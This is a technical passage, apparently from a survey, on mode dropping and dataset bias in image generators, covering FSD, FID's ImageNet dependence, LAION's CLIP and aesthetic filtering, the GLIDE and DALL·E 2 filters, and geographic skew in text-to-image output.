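$$\mathrm{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_t$ lists the average number of pixels of each class in the training photographs, and $\mu_g$ does the same for the generated images. The matrices $\Sigma_t$ and $\Sigma_g$ record how much each class's area varies from image to image and which classes tend to be large together, such as beds and cushions. The first term grows when the generator draws too much or too little of a class on average. The second grows when the amounts vary differently than they do in the photographs, for example if every generated bedroom has the same medium-sized window. $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

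| Compared with photographs of LSUN bedrooms | FSD |
|---|---|
| A second sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |

The first row shows the noise from using a finite sample, and all three generators are well above it. WGAN-GP, the oldest of them, drew too little of beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the real amounts of those objects but drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several kinds of furniture. Versions of Progressive GAN trained on other rooms also left out objects, including chairs and extractor hoods in kitchens, and coffee tables and ottomans in living rooms.

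Progressive GAN's churches had too few people, cars and fences, although the training photographs included all of these. Bau and colleagues were surprised to find that the model left them out rather than drawing them badly. Where a photograph would have a group of people in front of the church, the generated picture had pavement or grass, with no blur or distortion to suggest that anything was missing, so someone looking through the samples might never notice.

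### Proving that the generator can't draw something

A low pixel count has other possible explanations. The segmentation network might fail to recognise a badly drawn person, or the generator might draw people only very rarely. To rule these out, Bau and colleagues took a real photograph with people in it and searched for the closest picture the generator could produce.

The obvious method is to search for the random input $z$ that reproduces the photograph. This failed for Progressive GAN, which has 15 layers, because the search got stuck. They therefore cut the generator $G$ in two. The early layers turn $z$ into an intermediate set of numbers $r$, and the remaining layers, $G_f$, turn $r$ into an image. The search then looks for the best $r$:

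$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; \ell\big(x, G_f(r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the photograph and $\ell$ measures the difference between two images, both in their pixels and in the features of a recognition network. This is easier, and an omission it finds applies to the whole generator. Any image that $G$ can make passes through some $r$, so $G_f$ can make it too. In symbols, $\mathrm{range}(G) \subset \mathrm{range}(G_f)$. If no value of $r$ at all yields a picture with the person in it, no $z$ can yield one either. The reverse doesn't hold, because $G_f$ may be able to draw things for which the early layers never supply the right $r$. The method can prove an inability but not an ability.

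In practice, a second network first guesses $z$ from the photograph. The search starts from the $r$ that this guess produces and makes changes at each early layer, with a penalty that keeps them small. On 100 of the generator's own images, the method recovered the intermediate numbers and the pixels with correlations above 99%. When Bau and colleagues gave it photographs of churches, the reconstructions kept the building but lost large human figures and the parallel bars of a fence.

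The containment argument is sound, but it assumes that the search would have found a suitable $r$ if one existed. The accuracy test used generated images, for which a perfect $r$ always exists, probably close to the first guess. For a photograph of a crowd, a good $r$ could be much further away. This limitation is unlikely to change the conclusion about people, because the pixel counts also indicate that people are left out and don't depend on any search.

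### Missing from the data or dropped by the model

The same reconstructions show the effect of gaps in the training data. When given a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the bedroom generator produced something like a bed with a white sheet. It also reconstructed outdoor scenes poorly, and the church generator made indoor scenes look like outdoor ones. These errors reflect the data rather than a failure of training, since one set contains little but bedrooms and the other little but the outsides of churches.

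The model left out people in front of churches even though its training set included them. This kind of omission is even clearer in the three bedroom generators, because they trained on the same photographs. The cushions that WGAN-GP left out and StyleGAN drew must therefore have been in the data.

Frequency in the training images doesn't explain the omissions well. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator left people out more, and Bau and colleagues leave the reason open. Later studies of text-to-image models use a count of training images to predict success, but here that count would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

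A likely reason is that the GAN game punishes a bad drawing far more than an absence. For a given image, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the generator's distribution. Suppose that 10% of church photographs show people (an invented figure), and that a generator draws the other 90% perfectly and never draws a person. Its pictures are then slightly too common, and the discriminator gives them 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, instead of the ideal 0.5. If the generator tries to draw people and produces figures unlike any in the photographs, the discriminator gives those pictures 0. A generator that can't yet draw people well therefore does better by leaving them out, and the omission will be clean. Maximum likelihood works the other way, since it heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to images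 in the training set.

Comparing output with the training set reveals only what the model dropped. If neither the photographs nor the generated images contain wheelchair ramps, the area covered by ramps is zero in both, and the FSD doesn't change. Finding objects that are missing from both requires a comparison with some other collection, or with the world.

### What diffusion models changed

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from every training image, including those with people in them, so its training error rises if it neglects a difficult subject. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) compared a diffusion model with BigGAN-deep on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, using precision and recall. Both measures count images as similar when a recognition network produces similar features for them. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones. Recall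 is the share of real images that resemble generated ones, so it falls when a model leaves out part of its training data.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, no guidance | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, guidance 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, guidance 10 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The diffusion model also drew things missing from BigGAN-deep's samples, such as single flamingos, close-ups of ostrich heads, and a tench (a kind of fish) without a person holding it. BigGAN-deep drew the tench with a person holding it, much like the dumbbell that came with an arm, but here the training set did include fish on their own, and the GAN reproduced only the usual composition.

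Guidance pushes each denoising step towards images that a classifier assigns to the requested category. Like truncation, it gives up variety for quality, and strong guidance brought recall almost down to the GAN's level. Much of the variety that diffusion gains can therefore be lost when someone generates images. The gap was already small on single subjects, such as LSUN bedrooms, where recall was 0.48 for StyleGAN and 0.51 for diffusion. This suggests that GANs left out much more when trained on 1,000 categories together.

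Recall is a rough measure. *StudioGAN* (2022) reports a recall of 0.38 for BigGAN-deep and notes that recall sometimes disagrees with coverage, a similar measure. In a test on medical scans, *M3-Score* (2026) found that removing images to imitate mode dropping raised recall, because the measure sets its threshold for "close" from the images themselves, and the threshold loosens when there are fewer of them. This problem affects comparisons between samples of equal size less. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) also supports the ImageNet result, since it found that BigGAN-deep had a better FID than a small diffusion model but worse recall.

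By this measure, ImageNet generators now cover their data about as well as held-out real photographs do. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports recall between 0.56 and 0.68 for a range of recent models, and 0.66 for the real validation images.

Text-to-image models still omit specific things. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared real and generated images, as Bau did, but without a fixed list of objects. They used the captions of real images to generate new ones with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, then passed both sets through a network that breaks an image down into 32,000 learned visual concepts. They scored each concept from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning it was equally strong in both sets. Concepts that scored below 0.1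 in at least one model, and so were much weaker in the generated images, included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Those above 0.9 included wood backgrounds and palm trees. The captions may explain some of this, since a model is less likely to draw a bird feeder if the photograph's caption doesn't mention it.

Methods for speeding up diffusion models can also bring mode dropping back. Developers often train a "student" model to match the output of a slower "teacher" in fewer steps. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), every student beat its teacher when each had one attempt at a prompt. When each had up to 256 attempts and only the best counted, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of 20 comparisons. The students produced good pictures more reliably, but their pictures were less varied. The loss of variety depended on the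 training method, and one method, called MeanFlow, avoided it.

### FID and the categories of ImageNet

Bau and colleagues modelled their distance, the FSD, on FID, which dates from 2017 and uses the same formula. FID's inputs are 2,048 features from the second-to-last layer of Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, rather than the areas of 336 object classes. Researchers usually calculate the averages and covariances of these features over 50,000 images. The result mixes the quality of individual images with the variety of the whole set and, unlike the FSD, does not show which objects are missing.

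FID also depends on which categories ImageNet contains. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, mapped which parts of a generated portrait most influence the score. Because ImageNet has no category for people or faces, these were mostly things around the face, such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. A generator can therefore improve its FID by matching how often such objects appear in the real images.

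Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then measured how far this effect goes. Without changing the generator, they produced 250,000 portraits with StyleGAN2, weighted them to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 according to those weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally count as a breakthrough, but the selected portraits looked no better than the others. When measured with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, rather than Inception, the distance fell by only 4%. Matching only the most likely ImageNet label for each image lowered FID by about 11%.

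A GAN whose discriminator used a network pretrained on ImageNet reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2 on faces, but its faces were visibly more distorted. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think that information about ImageNet's categories accidentally leaked into the generator through the discriminator. ImageNet's list of categories can therefore affect which generator appears best even when none of the generators was trained on ImageNet.

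FID is still useful within these limits. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider it dependable for tracking a single training run, but less dependable for comparing models with different designs. In controlled tests on two small sets of labelled images, *What FID Hides* (2026) found that FID detected missing classes better than the other measures tested.

FID is still the most popular measure in 2026, though *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) criticises researchers for often using it without considering its limitations. On ImageNet, it no longer distinguishes the best generators' output from real images. Yang and colleagues found that the real validation images have an FID of 1.68 against the training set, while many recent generators score below 1.5 (lower is better). They reached 0.72 by training a generator to minimise FID directly. In a separate comparison, people still preferred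 real photographs to the output of the strongest generator tested. The way ImageNet was collected may partly explain why generators can score better than real images. The validation images came from a later search and differ in content, as with the kayaks under "canoe", so a generator that copies the training set's proportions can match it more closely than they do.

Yang and colleagues also trained versions of one generator to match other networks' features. Several of these versions had a worse FID than the original model but produced objects with better structure. The researchers recommend dividing each network's distance for the generated images by its distance for the validation images, then averaging the results over six networks. The validation images therefore score 1, and the researchers' best generator at 256 × 256 pixels scored 1.89.

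A common alternative is to keep FID's formula but use features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports this distance alongside FID because it agrees better with human judgement. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that the distance behaves differently depending on the reference dataset, whether the features come from DINOv2 or the network FID normally uses. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 more denoising steps improved its score on a model of human preference but worsened its FID against COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. The same change improved FID against some other reference sets.

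## 2021 to 2022: Web-scraped images and the filters applied to them

ImageNet, Places and LSUN all started from lists of words that people chose. Text-to-image models need many more captioned pictures than paid workers could sort, so dataset builders began to take both pictures and text from web pages as they found them. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs in 2021 but kept the dataset private. LAION, a non-profit that the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded the same year, built a public replacement. Each step of LAION's process favoured some kinds of picture over others, even though it used no list of categories.

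### From web page to training pair

LAION's source was Common Crawl, a public archive that saves about 3 billion web pages a month. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, searched it for images with alt text, the description that a screen reader reads aloud to a blind visitor. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or an image file under 5 kilobytes, removed duplicates, and ran CLIP on the rest. CLIP converts the image into a list of numbers $u$ and the text into another list $v$, and the score of the pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

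$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

They kept pairs that scored at least 0.3, a cut-off they chose by looking at examples, which left 413 million. A year later, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to 5.85 billion pairs, with cut-offs of 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for everything else. Filtering with CLIP removed about 90% of the roughly 50 billion candidates.

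Requiring alt text already affects what a dataset contains. *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's investigation of LAION-5B, reports that under 40% of images on the web have any. Pinterest supplies nearly 155 million of the dataset's image-caption pairs, or one in forty. Another 140 million come from the shop platform Shopify, whose sellers write alt text to rank higher in search results, and 72 million come from SlidePlayer, which seems to fill it in automatically from the PowerPoint slides it hosts. Products and slides are therefore common in LAION-5B for reasons unrelated to how often people see them. The captions have a commercial slant too. For example, the caption for a picture of heart-shaped sunglasses includes the name of a swimwear brand.

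Most of the remaining selection depends on the CLIP score. Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of all pairs lie within 0.01 of the cut-off, so raising it by that much would have removed 937 million. The highest-scoring pictures mostly contain writing that matches the alt text. A pair stays if CLIP connects the picture with the words, and CLIP can do this better for some subjects than for others. Buschek and Thorp therefore go too far in concluding that what an image contains plays no part in whether it stays.

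*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a 2026 textbook, says that OpenAI built CLIP's own training set by searching for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries, taking at most 20,000 pairs for each. Because LAION filtered its pairs with CLIP, it indirectly inherited a kind of category list. A correctly captioned photograph of something CLIP had rarely seen could easily fall below the cut-off, while a poster with its title printed on it would pass. LAION's published data can't be used to measure how often this happened, because it leaves out the rejected pairs. DataComp, a later dataset that also uses CLIP filtering, has an unfiltered version, so researchers can compare the pairs before and after the cut, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) explains. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that the small CLIP model they used for LAION would keep some mismatched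 pairs and lose some good ones.

Language detection then split the collection into 2.32 billion pairs with English text, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion with no clear language. A developer who trains only on the English part, as Stability AI largely did for Stable Diffusion, leaves out any image of a wedding or street market captioned in Russian or Chinese. The detector also labelled over 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, but most of those Buschek and Thorp checked were in English or another language.

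LAION's main safety measure was to tag images rather than remove them. A classifier scored each image for sexual content and flagged about 3% of them, and LAION let developers decide what to exclude. LAION did try to remove illegal images, again using CLIP, but in 2023 Stanford researchers identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and LAION withdrew the dataset.

### A score for how much people would like a picture

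Stable Diffusion's first version trained on LAION's English image-caption pairs and then on a subset that a program had selected for beauty. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how this program was trained to predict how much people would say they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The program multiplies each of CLIP's numbers for the image by a fixed weight and adds up the results. More complex models predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but Schuhmann preferred the pictures that the simple one ranked highest.

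The ratings came from three sources. The counts below are from *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) and differ somewhat from Schuhmann's.

| Source of ratings | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210.1 | Users of a photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
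| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The AVA photographs date from 2002 to 2012, and the contest's users scored each one against a theme, such as skyscapes. Photographs on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, so the predictor may have learned to score images lower for their subject as well as their quality. Buschek and Thorp looked up the contest site's 50 most active reviewers and found that 39 of the roughly 41 who gave a location were in the United States, Canada or Europe. The second set consists of AI-generated images, and 50 people gave 87.4% of its ratings.

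Schuhmann scored 2.37 billion English-captioned images for aesthetic quality and published several subsets based on the scores. About 600 million images scored 5 or higher, 12 million scored 6 or higher, and 625,000 scored 6.5 or higher. The Stable Diffusion team used the subset scoring 5 or higher, which excluded about three quarters of the English-captioned images.

### What passed the cut

In 2022, Andy Baio and Simon Willison made the captions of the images scoring 6 or higher searchable. There were 12,096,835 of these images, about 2% of the subset used for training, according to Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*. Baio found that nearly half came from 100 web domains. Pinterest was again the largest, with 8.5%, followed by Fine Art America, which sells prints and posters, with 5.8%. Of the 25 artists named most often in the captions, three were alive. Thomas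 Kinkade, who painted glowing cottages, led with 9,268 images. Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist, had 15, although his name was one of the most popular additions to prompts.

Taylor and colleagues tested the predictor on art outside LAION. Only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art scored 6.5 or higher. Sixty of these were Japanese woodblock prints, and none came from the departments of Egyptian, Islamic or African art. On the website WikiArt, 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí.

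The effect on Stable Diffusion was smaller than these results suggest, because its cut-off was 5. The median score was 5.51 for Picasso and 5.17 for Dalí, so most of their works would have passed. More than half of the images would have failed in several groups, including abstract paintings (median 4.94), the museum's department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania (4.71), Islamic art (4.56), and Greek and Roman art (4.29). The median for European paintings was 5.73. The predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures, and the departments with low scores hold many three-dimensional objects, so culture isn't the only possible reason for the gap.

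Among the images scoring 6.5 or higher, captions mentioning women were also more common than chance would predict, and captions mentioning men were less common. This may reflect how photographers light and pose women rather than a preference for women as such. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) points out more generally that earlier audits hadn't separated a person's attributes from the composition of the picture.

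In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) estimate that 32.9% of the LAION subset scoring 5 or higher, or over 191 million images, contains artwork. They found artwork in about 1% of COCO and 3% of SA-1B, two large sets of photographs. In SA-1B they counted logos, stamps and sculptures as well as paintings, so paintings probably make up less than a third of the LAION subset.

Stable Diffusion trained on huge numbers of paintings and drawings, many with the artist's name in the caption, so users could request a style by typing that name. This explains much of the difference between Stable Diffusion and the ImageNet generators, which had no categories for styles. The share of artwork in the training data doesn't show how much the model needed, however. Ren and colleagues' experiments with a model trained only on photographs suggest that a few examples can be enough to add a style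 later.

### Removing people from GLIDE

Aesthetic filtering changes the proportions of a dataset, but developers have also tried to remove whole subjects. In 2021, OpenAI tried to remove images of people from the training data for the public version of GLIDE, a text-to-image diffusion model. According to *GLIDE* (2021), OpenAI labelled several thousand images by whether they showed people, trained a classifier on CLIP's features for those images, and set it to miss fewer than 1% of the images with people. The researchers checked 1,024 further images by eye and found no people that the classifier had missed.

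The filter worked, in that testers who tried to generate people with the model got no recognisable ones. It didn't have to remove every image of a person to do this. If 100 million of the original images had shown people (an invented figure), a miss rate of 0.5% would have left 500,000 of them, a tiny share of the dataset. When the testers steered the model with a CLIP network trained on unfiltered data, it produced some recognisable facial expressions. The same CLIP network did about as well with a public ImageNet generator, so the expressions did not necessarily come from images the filter had missed. Nguyen and colleagues had earlier produced images of ballrooms from an ImageNet generator in much the same way.

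Filtering also made the model worse at drawing things that nobody had tried to remove. It drew "orange triangle" and "recycling symbol" less well than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full data, and was worse at unusual combinations such as a hedgehog using a calculator. *GLIDE* suggests that the smaller dataset caused the trouble with symbols. The evidence for these side effects is a few sets of sample images, without a count of failures.

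Removing people didn't remove social associations either. The filtered model drew more pink toys for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys".

### Women, men and the filters of DALL·E 2

OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 model. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data. Most of the removed images were neither violent nor sexual, because OpenAI had set the classifiers to catch nearly every image that was. To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models that differed only in whether their data was filtered. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered one drew almost only men.

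OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. It suspected that the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often, that the classifiers were biased, or both. LAION's aesthetic score had favoured captions that mention women, so two common kinds of filter can shift the share of such captions in opposite directions.

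The caption counts alone can't explain the change in the images of CEOs. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common at first, the filter would have reduced the share of "woman" among the two from 50% to 0.86/(0.86 + 0.94), or 47.8%. Among pictures with business captions, the filter may have removed a larger share of those showing women. Guidance, which reduces variety to improve quality, may also have magnified a small difference. *GLIDE* reports that guidance strengthened a similar imbalance, the tendency to draw churches for "a religious place".

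OpenAI corrected the balance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose that a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The result is two thirds cats, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered set, using equal numbers of each, and weighted each image by the ratio of the two probabilities:

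$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)} = \frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}$$

Here $p_u$ and $p_f$ are the distributions of images before and after filtering. If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The average weighted loss over the filtered set then equals the average ordinary loss over the unfiltered set, except that weighting cannot replace the kinds of image that the filter removed entirely.

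The method only works if the classifier is fairly weak. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's exact rule, so every image that survived would have the same ratio $p_u/p_f$. All the weights would then be equal, and nothing would change. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could pick up broad categories but not the exact rule. With the weights, the frequencies of both "woman" and "man" in the captions came within 1% of their original values. OpenAI also reports that the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had found earlier, but it gives no counts for the generated images.

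A year later, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

### Stable Diffusion 2 and the missing styles

Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, was trained on data strictly filtered using LAION's sexual-content tags. Fortune (2022) reported that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, told users that a public model shouldn't be able to draw both children and pornography. Users soon complained that the new model was worse at drawing people and celebrities and no longer responded to the prompt phrase "in the style of Greg Rutkowski".

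Two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter and further training. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company acknowledged that the earlier filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". It reported that the new version produced better anatomy and hands, and more art styles, but it didn't publish counts of people before and after the change or test the two versions on the same prompts. The looser filter plausibly helped, since the tags had produced many false positives, but 2.1 also had more data and more training, so the filter change can't be credited with all of the improvement.

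The loss of Rutkowski's style had another explanation. According to The Decoder, Mostaque said that Stability AI hadn't removed artists' works from the data but had replaced the network that turns the prompt into numbers, switching from OpenAI's CLIP to a version trained by LAION. This fits Baio's finding of only 15 captions with Rutkowski's name in 2% of the training subset, although the rest may have contained more. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on a different, unpublished set of images and captions, so it may have associated the name with his style more strongly than LAION's version did. Nobody tested this by swapping only the text network, so the evidence is limited to users' reports and the company's account. If the explanation is right, a complete list of the generator's training images would have to include those used to train its text network.

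### Telling datasets apart

All these filters have effects that a network can detect. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros devised a game called "Name That Dataset!", in which a program predicts which collection a photograph came from. The programs of the time did well, although the task should be hard if the collections are varied samples of the same visual world. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) summarises their conclusion that most of the difference came from the collections' different goals, and that some remained even when the photographs contained only the same type of object.

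Over the next decade, datasets became thousands of times larger and less dependent on hand-picked categories. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, using YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (images and captions from the web) and DataComp. After training on a million images from each, a network identified the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew several sets of images at random from a single dataset and trained a network to tell them apart. It could only do so by memorising individual images, and even that became impossible as the number of images grew.

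They also tried all 20 possible groups of three from six datasets, which included LAION, DataComp, ImageNet and a set from Wikipedia. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 groups. It was between 62.8% and 72.1% in the other four, which are the four groups that contain both LAION and DataComp. A network that always recognised the third dataset but guessed between those two would score 66.7%, so the tested network evidently had great trouble telling them apart. Both collections come from Common Crawl and passed through a CLIP filter.

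A network could in principle identify which dataset an image came from by its compression or file size. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the images in YFCC, CC and DataComp and trained a new network each time.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original images | 82.0% |
| Images rebuilt by a network that may hide compression traces | 77.4% |
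| Outlines of objects only | 73.2% |
| A map of which object is where | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence description | 63.8% |
| The average colour only | 48.5% |

The sentence contains no pixels, so the datasets must differ in what they show. Flickr's photographs are darker on average and show more outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

Zeng and colleagues then trained a separate diffusion model on each of the three datasets, without captions, and repeated the test on the generated images. A network identified the right source dataset 77.6% of the time, nearly as often as for the real images. Generators therefore seem to reproduce the biases of their training dataset. Some of the accuracy may come from incidental differences between the three separately trained generators. Training two generators on random halves of the same dataset would help check this.

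*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes how other researchers have since used the test on brain scans, licence plates and text. For image generators, the results suggest that web data isn't neutral just because nobody chose the categories. If YFCC, CC and DataComp were all random samples of the same web, a model couldn't tell them apart, as in Liu and He's control. Models can tell them apart, so at most one of the three can match the web's proportions. The test can't show which one does, if any, or whether any of them resembles the world outside the web. Similar datasets aren't necessarily neutral either. LAION and DataComp may be hard to tell apart because the same kinds of picture are missing from both.

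## 2022 to 2026: What models draw when the prompt leaves the choice to them

The prompt "a house" names no country, building material or kind of street, but a picture of a house has to show all three. The prompt "a doctor" likewise leaves open the doctor's sex, age, skin colour and surroundings. Researchers call such prompts underspecified. If $a$ stands for one way of filling in a missing detail, such as the country, the distribution of pictures for a prompt $c$ is

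$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\, p(x \mid a, c)$$

For a prompt $c$, the training data determines $p(a \mid c)$, the share of each country $a$ among the training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. Someone who types "a house in Peru" specifies the country but leaves the street, the weather and the owner's wealth to the data.

### How a majority can grow

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of the pictures captioned "house" in a training set come from one region. A model that matches the proportions in its training set draws that region's houses 70% of the time. A user who asks for four pictures has a 24% chance of getting all four from that region, so most such users would see at least one house from elsewhere.

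Guidance can change this by favouring pictures that fit the prompt clearly. Its effect is roughly

$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)^w$$

where $w$ is its strength. Suppose that a picture of a house from the majority region has a 60% chance of a caption like "a house", while one from elsewhere has a 40% chance, because people more often call it a villa or a hut. Each unit of $w$ then multiplies the majority's odds by 1.5. At $w = 1$ its share rises from 70% to 78%, and at $w = 6$, a typical strength, to 96%. The chance that all four pictures show the same region is then 86%. The effect depends on the captions, though. If both kinds of house fit the word equally well, the share stays at 70%, and if the minority's houses fit it better, their share rises.

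Further training on people's preferences can have a similar effect. Suppose 70% of the houses a model draws are of the majority kind. It draws two at a time, and raters who see one of each kind pick the majority kind 60% of the time. The majority's share among the winners is then $0.49 + 0.42 \times 0.6$, or 74%. If the model is trained to match the winners, a second round raises the share to 78%. To measure either effect in a real model, researchers would change only the guidance or the preference training and count how often each country appears in the output.

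### Which countries the training pictures come from

ImageNet was already heavily American. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to estimate which country pictures came from. Of the ImageNet pictures whose country they could estimate, about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. They could also estimate the country for about 2 million of the 9 million freely licensed web pictures in Open Images, and over 32% of those came from the United States.

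Researchers asked people in Hyderabad to find online pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to mislabel these pictures as chain mail. A generator trained on ImageNet's "bridegroom" pictures would probably draw few grooms dressed like these men. The dataset's animal pictures are geographically skewed too. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 62% of ImageNet's "jay" pictures show the blue jay, a North American species.

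*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) measured which countries appear in the captions of three English datasets, including Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION. The study collected up to a million captions for each of 20 ordinary things, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses. Google's Gemini model found the place names and matched them to countries with the help of a geographical database, and a classifier then removed pictures that didn't show the thing named. North America accounted for 42.8% of the Re-LAION captions matched to a country, Europe for 30.8%, Asia for 16.7%, and Africa, South America and Oceania together for 9.7%. The number of captions for a country correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.84) and only weakly with its population (0.26).

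These shares cover fewer than half of the captions, because 55.1% name no place. Among kitchen captions, 83% name none. Captions without a place most resemble the prompt "a kitchen", so they probably have the most influence on what a model draws by default. Their images could come from a different mix of countries than the rest, since people may be more likely to name a country when they photograph it as visitors.

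Filtering captions by language also changes the mix of places. South America accounts for 1.8% of the located English captions but 26.4% of the Spanish ones, and Japan is the most common country in Japanese captions. Stable Diffusion was trained largely on the English captions, so it missed the Spanish ones. Adding them would also have brought in more European pictures, since Europe accounts for 40.9% of them. The non-English counts are less certain because Basu and colleagues translated those captions by machine first. The counts show what an English-only filter removes, but none of the researchers cited here trained matching models with and without the filter to see how the pictures change.

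### Testing the output by country

In the earliest of the three studies, *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate pictures from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The pictures showed ten things, including a house, a city, a flag and a wedding. Half came from prompts that named no country, and half from prompts that named the rater's own. The raters scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected such things in their surroundings.

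| Raters' country | No country in the prompt | Country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 |

Naming the United States raised the score by only 0.19, against 1.60 for Japan, which suggests that the default was already close to American. India's high score is harder to explain. Indian raters don't seem to have been unusually generous, since they scored pictures of India slightly lower than British raters scored pictures of Britain. Across the 27 countries, scores for the defaults rose with population but had no relation to income per person. With about 20 raters per country and four pictures of each thing from each model, small differences between countries mean little. A high score doesn't prove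 that a picture shows the rater's country, because the same suburban house could look familiar in both Ohio and Ontario.

Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *DIG In*. They compared the output of five models with GeoDE, a collection of objects photographed by residents of six world regions, and calculated precision and coverage, which is similar to recall. When the prompt named only an object, both measures were quite similar across regions. This may differ from the survey's result because GeoDE has close views of things like bags, dogs and stoves, which vary less between countries than flags, cities and weddings do. The comparison also relied on features from an ImageNet classifier, which may miss differences that residents notice.

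Gaps were larger when the prompt named a region, with lower scores for Africa and West Asia than for Europe. Cars "in Africa" were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like settings, which are rare in the real photographs. Naming a country instead of a region made the pictures more varied for most models. The result also depended on the real photographs used for comparison. With Dollar Street, a collection that deliberately includes poor and remote homes, naming the region improved the scores for Africa. Hall and colleagues suggest this is because its photographs look more like the models' stereotypes.

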